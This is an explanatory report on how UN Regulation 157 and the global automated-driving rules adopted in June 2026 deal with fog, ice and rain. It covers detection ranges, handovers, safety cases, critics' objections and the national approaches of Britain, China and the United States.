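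The specified maximum speed depends on how far ahead the system can reliably detect a target. The regulation gives a minimum detection range for each speed and assumes braking at 5 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient (μ) of about 0.5. The distance left after subtracting the braking distance from each range determines how much time the system has to react. The last three columns show how fast a car with only the minimum range could go on slippery roads and still stop within that range, if it reacts in 0.5 seconds.

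| Specified maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Time left for reacting | Highest speed, wet road (μ = 0.4) | Highest speed, hard ice (μ = 0.2) | Highest speed, very slippery ice (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 1.1 s | 60 km/h | 45 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 0.5 s | 89 km/h | 64 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 0.5 s | 117 km/h | 84 km/h | 60 km/h |

When a car cannot brake at 5 m/s², "e.g. on slippery roads", the regulation requires the system to lower its maximum speed to suit its actual detection range and "actual deceleration capability". This is the right requirement, but it depends on information about grip that a cruising car usually lacks. The clauses on speed and sensing do not specify how to estimate grip or how accurate the estimate must be.

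Fog is easier to fit into the scheme, because the list that gives a detection range for each speed can also be used to find the speed for a given range. If fog cuts the detection range to 60 m, the matching speed is 80 km/h, and for 50 m it is 70 km/h. The regulation also requires the system to detect conditions that reduce its range and to compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

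A system must also obey local traffic rules, including Germany's 50 km/h limit in dense fog. That limit would apply even if the car's radar could detect a stopped lorry 150 m away. The system therefore has to estimate how far a person could see, as well as how far its own sensors reach.

The regulation's minimum following distances don't change with the weather. At 60 km/h a car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle in front. If both are on ice, the front car's tyres might have a friction coefficient of 0.3 and the automated car's 0.2. If the front car then brakes as hard as it can, the automated car reacts in 0.5 seconds and still hits it at 16 km/h. The general duty to adapt speed to bad weather should prevent this, but a car designed to rely on the minimum gap alone would not be safe. The regulation gives no distances of its own above 60 km/h and refers to national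 law.

### Handing over in bad weather

A system under Regulation 157 does not have to handle every kind of weather. The regulation lists "inclement weather" among its examples of unplanned events, along with roadworks and missing lane markings. When the system detects such an event, it must issue a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over.

The driver may have been looking at a screen in the car until then, but must be belted in and available. The car monitors this through signs such as eye closure and head movement. The handover then proceeds as follows:

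1. The car displays the demand, adds a sound or a vibration, and switches off any films or games on its own screens.
2. Within 4 seconds it must intensify the warning.
3. After 10 seconds at the earliest, if the driver has not responded, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², in the safest place it can reach.
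4. The system then switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until the next time the engine starts.

At 130 km/h, a car that kept its speed for 10 seconds and then stopped would cover 524 m. If the system first detects a fog bank 150 m ahead, the car reaches it after 4.2 seconds, well before the system may begin the manoeuvre. The regulation allows an earlier start for severe vehicle or system failures, but it defines these as component faults, so fog would not normally count.

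The system must therefore still drive in fog, at least for a short time, after it issues a transition demand. The regulation lets it slow down while it waits for the driver. If its range inside the fog will be 60 m, it should enter at no more than 80 km/h, which means braking at about 2.7 m/s² from the moment it recognises the fog. Most drivers would find that firm but not alarming. If the system recognises the fog only 50 m away, it would have to brake at 8.1 m/s², which is about the most a dry road allows.

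A driver who does respond has to make a difficult judgement with little time to prepare. Drivers tend to go too fast in fog anyway, and someone who was watching a film a few seconds earlier is unlikely to do better.

The regulation also requires the car to confirm its own performance "at all times". It gives the example of checking that the system has detected an object at or beyond its declared range since starting. That check would reveal a badly aligned sensor in clear weather but would miss fog that formed later in the drive, so the continuous check has to do more than the example suggests.

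The compulsory data recorder does not help much with this question either. It must log each transition demand, the type of reason for it and the time, but the minimum list does not include the car's estimates of detection range, road grip or maximum operational speed. Investigators may therefore not learn what the car had estimated when it issued the demand.

### Avoiding the weather altogether

A maker can also comply by not letting its system run in difficult weather. Mercedes-Benz did this with Drive Pilot, which Germany approved in December 2021 as the first system under Regulation 157. It works only on suitable motorways, by day, without rain, and at temperatures above about 4 °C. Its top speed was 60 km/h at first and later rose to 95 km/h.

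These limits replace most of the judgement about grip with a thermometer and a check for moisture. Black ice is rare on a dry motorway in daylight at 5 °C, so the car seldom needs to tell ice from water. The margin of a few degrees helps because a road surface can be colder than the air above it. However, the system is unavailable for much of a German winter, and the human drives in all the conditions where judging the road is hard. A low crash rate for such a system would therefore not be evidence of good judgement in bad weather.

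Few drivers seem to have wanted Drive Pilot on those terms. In January 2026 the German press reported that Mercedes was leaving it out of the revised S-Class, the company's flagship saloon, because of low demand and high costs.

### The rules adopted in June 2026

The forum adopted the new rules in two versions because its members belong to two treaties. It wrote a UN Regulation for countries in the 1958 agreement, which recognise each other's approvals. The United States and China belong to a 1998 agreement instead, under which each country decides how to bring a global technical regulation into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the negotiations, lists the two texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

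Sources disagree about when the rules take effect. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) expected entry into force about a month after its report of 8 July. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The official treaty notice, issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), supports the later date for the UN Regulation. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of the notice, by about 30 January 2027. The global technical regulation has no single starting date for carmakers, because it binds them only in countries that have written it into national law.

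According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, the global version requires makers to describe the operational design domain, including weather and lighting. They must also run a safety management system with regular audits, monitor their vehicles after they go on sale, and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

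The draft sets only general requirements for driving itself. The system must "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance", and its driving "shall not cause a collision". The draft specifies no minimum detection range, assumed braking rate or following distance, and Sidley notes that it sets no quantitative performance requirements.

### Leaving the domain with no driver to call

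The new rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user", a person who can take over, from features that do not. If a fallback user fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle-security company Autocrypt. A driverless vehicle must reach that condition without asking a person to take over.

Negotiators are still working out what this means when the weather exceeds a vehicle's limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal to correct draft guidance that had suggested the two kinds of feature could meet different standards. In the corrected version, both must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. But another proposal four days later, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), removed a different explanation because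 the group had not "fully explored" how the two kinds of vehicle would differ in reaching that condition.

In September 2026 Britain submitted a list of open questions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they include how to assess the risk of stopping, whether the feature must switch off after stopping, and what a driverless feature should record after leaving its domain.

Choosing a safe place to stop in a storm requires the same judgement about water, ice and visibility as driving through it. Waymo's incidents involving a flooded car park in Atlanta and a blocked lane in San Francisco show why that judgement matters.

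If motorway exits are 10 km apart, a car at 100 km/h may need up to six minutes to leave. It must therefore start to leave before conditions reach the worst it can handle, with enough margin to drive safely through whatever the weather could become in those six minutes. If the maker excludes visibility below 100 m, for example, the car might have to start leaving when visibility falls to 300 m. A forecast or reports from other cars would let the operator set a smaller margin.

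The guidance document is unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026) reports that the forum's working group on automated vehicles submitted it for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. Amendments to the rules would come later, with drafts due by January 2028 and final proposals by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

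Some of the proposed amendments would matter in bad weather. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, want a car to stop by itself instead of starting a handover if too little time remains to complete one safely. This could apply when a fog bank appears 150 m ahead. They also want to allow early notice of a possible handover, which a car could give when a forecast worsens. Britain has suggested possible rules for what a vehicle should do when it expects help from remote staff and does not get it, as may happen when a storm stops many cars at once.

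### Fixed values or a safety case

The two approaches differ most in clear weather. The working group approved the drafts of the new rules in January 2026. In March, Japan's representative, co-chair of the group that wrote them, explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

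| | Regulation 157 (2020) | Rules adopted in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range | At least 46 to 150 m, depending on speed | No fixed value |
| Assumed braking | 5 m/s² | No fixed value |
| Speed in bad weather | The system sets a maximum operational speed | The maker states its weather limits and argues that the system is safe within them |
| Beyond the system's limits | Transition demand, then a stop | Handover if there is a fallback user, otherwise a stop |
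| Main proof | Track and road tests, and an assessment of the maker's safety approach | Safety case, audits and monitoring, with optional tests by the authority |

A fixed value is easy to check and the same for every maker. An inspector can place a target on a track and test whether the car detects it at 150 m. But such tests usually take place in good conditions. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, for example, uses a test surface that grips better than most real roads. For conditions that its tests omit, Regulation 157 relies on an assessment of the maker's documents. Its clauses on low visibility and slippery roads likewise require the maker to describe its strategies and inspectors to judge them. Regulation 157, the older rule, therefore already depends largely on the maker's argument in bad weather.

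A safety case can cover conditions that no test anticipates. A maker might claim that on ice its car never drives too fast to stop within its sight distance. To support this, the maker would argue that the car recognises ice at least 99 percent of the time, or else assumes ice is present below a certain temperature. The evidence would be measured error rates and stopping distances on prepared ice. An assessor could challenge any of these steps, for example by asking whether the tests included black ice at night.

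A safety case covers only the hazards its writers thought of. If nobody had considered what a car should do after detecting deep water on a fast road, the car could drive in even if the rest of the argument were sound. Monitoring after sale is meant to catch such gaps, but one at Waymo came to light only after a car ended up in a creek.

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, combine performance requirements and tests with the maker's own documentation because the EU considers these systems too complex for tests alone. A UN amendment could take the same approach to weather, for instance by requiring every system approved for freezing conditions to stop for an obstacle on a track of known low grip.

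### What critics object to

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' group, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, commented on the draft in February 2026, and both complained that its central standard cannot be measured. The rules require a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but neither group could find a method in the draft for showing that a system does so.

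The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) wants measurable scenarios to replace the comparison, and a simpler standard of no unreasonable risk until then. It also objects that a flat ban on causing collisions does not account for blocked sensors or the physics of stopping distances. That objection is weak on speed, since Ohio's assured-clear-distance rule is just as absolute for human drivers. A driver who cannot stop in time has an excuse if no careful person could have allowed for the hazard, such as a car that swerves across the road at the last moment, but a driver can allow for visible fog.

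Consumer Reports (2026) is more concerned about who checks the evidence. It argues that without an independent assessment, a safety case could become a paper exercise in which the maker alone decides that its vehicle is safe enough. It wants crash reports to include the distance driven, whether the system was outside its domain and whether it had prompted a human to take over. Those details would have helped outsiders assess Tesla's Full Self-Driving, whose crash rate in fog they cannot calculate. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults, 79 percent supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles.

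The carmakers reply that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in such depth, and that reviews before sale would delay technology that could save lives. They would rather have regulators audit documents and investigate problems afterwards. But regulators who lack the expertise to review a safety case before sale will also struggle to audit one, and weather faults can stay hidden until the first severe winter. The carmakers' concern about delay is stronger for updates. Waymo narrowed its operational design domain within a day of the San Antonio accident, and a rule requiring approval for every change would have slowed that. An authority could let makers narrow a domain at once and review only changes that widen it.

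The Alliance also argues that makers already have good reason to define their domains precisely, since a vague domain would require more testing. This argument is less convincing for weather, because Waymo has published no snow depth or temperature at which its cars stop, and "heavy rain" can mean 10 mm an hour to one maker and 50 mm to another.

### Comparison with a careful human driver

The rules do not define the careful driver, so the makers will have to. A proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have each maker explain how it determined the careful driver's level of safety and allowed for national differences. Those differences are large in winter, when a careful driver in northern Finland has winter tyres and years of practice on ice, while one in Texas may stay at home.

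Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British criminal law defines careless driving in almost the same words, so courts have long experience of applying this standard to people who crash in fog or on ice. Courts can also consult the Highway Code, which advises a gap of at least two seconds on a dry road, at least twice the dry-road gap on a wet road and up to ten times the dry-road gap on ice. At 60 km/h these gaps are 33 m, 67 m and up to 333 m. Regulation 157's minimum at that speed is 26.7 m in any weather.

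An approval authority has to judge a machine in advance, across millions of situations, whereas British courts judge a driver after something has gone wrong, when they know what the road was like. Comparing crash rates measures the machine against average drivers rather than careful ones, even though it is the simpler method.

Other measures could give earlier warning than crashes. Researchers for the European Commission tested two of them on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.83. Neither measure accounts for grip, so a 30 m gap counts as equally safe on dry asphalt and on ice. In winter, the distance measure would have to compare the gap with the stopping distance on the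 actual surface.

Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported in June that China's own standard would build on the global regulation with more specific requirements for Levels 3 and 4. China published that standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the user of a Level 3 system does not take over, the vehicle must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so.

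### The United States

The United States helped write the global regulation but has no federal standard for automated driving. US vehicle standards must be objective, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. A safety case does not fit this system easily, and Sidley's lawyers think the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules.

The legal duty to slow down for bad weather doesn't fit in a federal standard either. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that such a standard cannot simply refer to traffic laws, because they come from states and cities and often call for judgement. California's rule, for example, depends on what speed is "reasonable or prudent". A federal standard would have to turn that into something measurable, such as a maximum stopping distance on a surface with a stated coefficient of friction (μ).

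US regulators and lawmakers have made several attempts to fill the gap. NHTSA (2024) proposed a national programme in which applicants would submit independent assessments of their safety cases. In January 2026 the agency asked for comments on the UN draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), partly to inform possible US action. In February Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

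On 31 July 2026 NHTSA also began updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters that include roadworks, emergency responders, safety cases and remote assistance. None of the titles mentions weather, although a chapter on system capabilities could cover it. The agency is taking comments on the topics until 31 July 2027.
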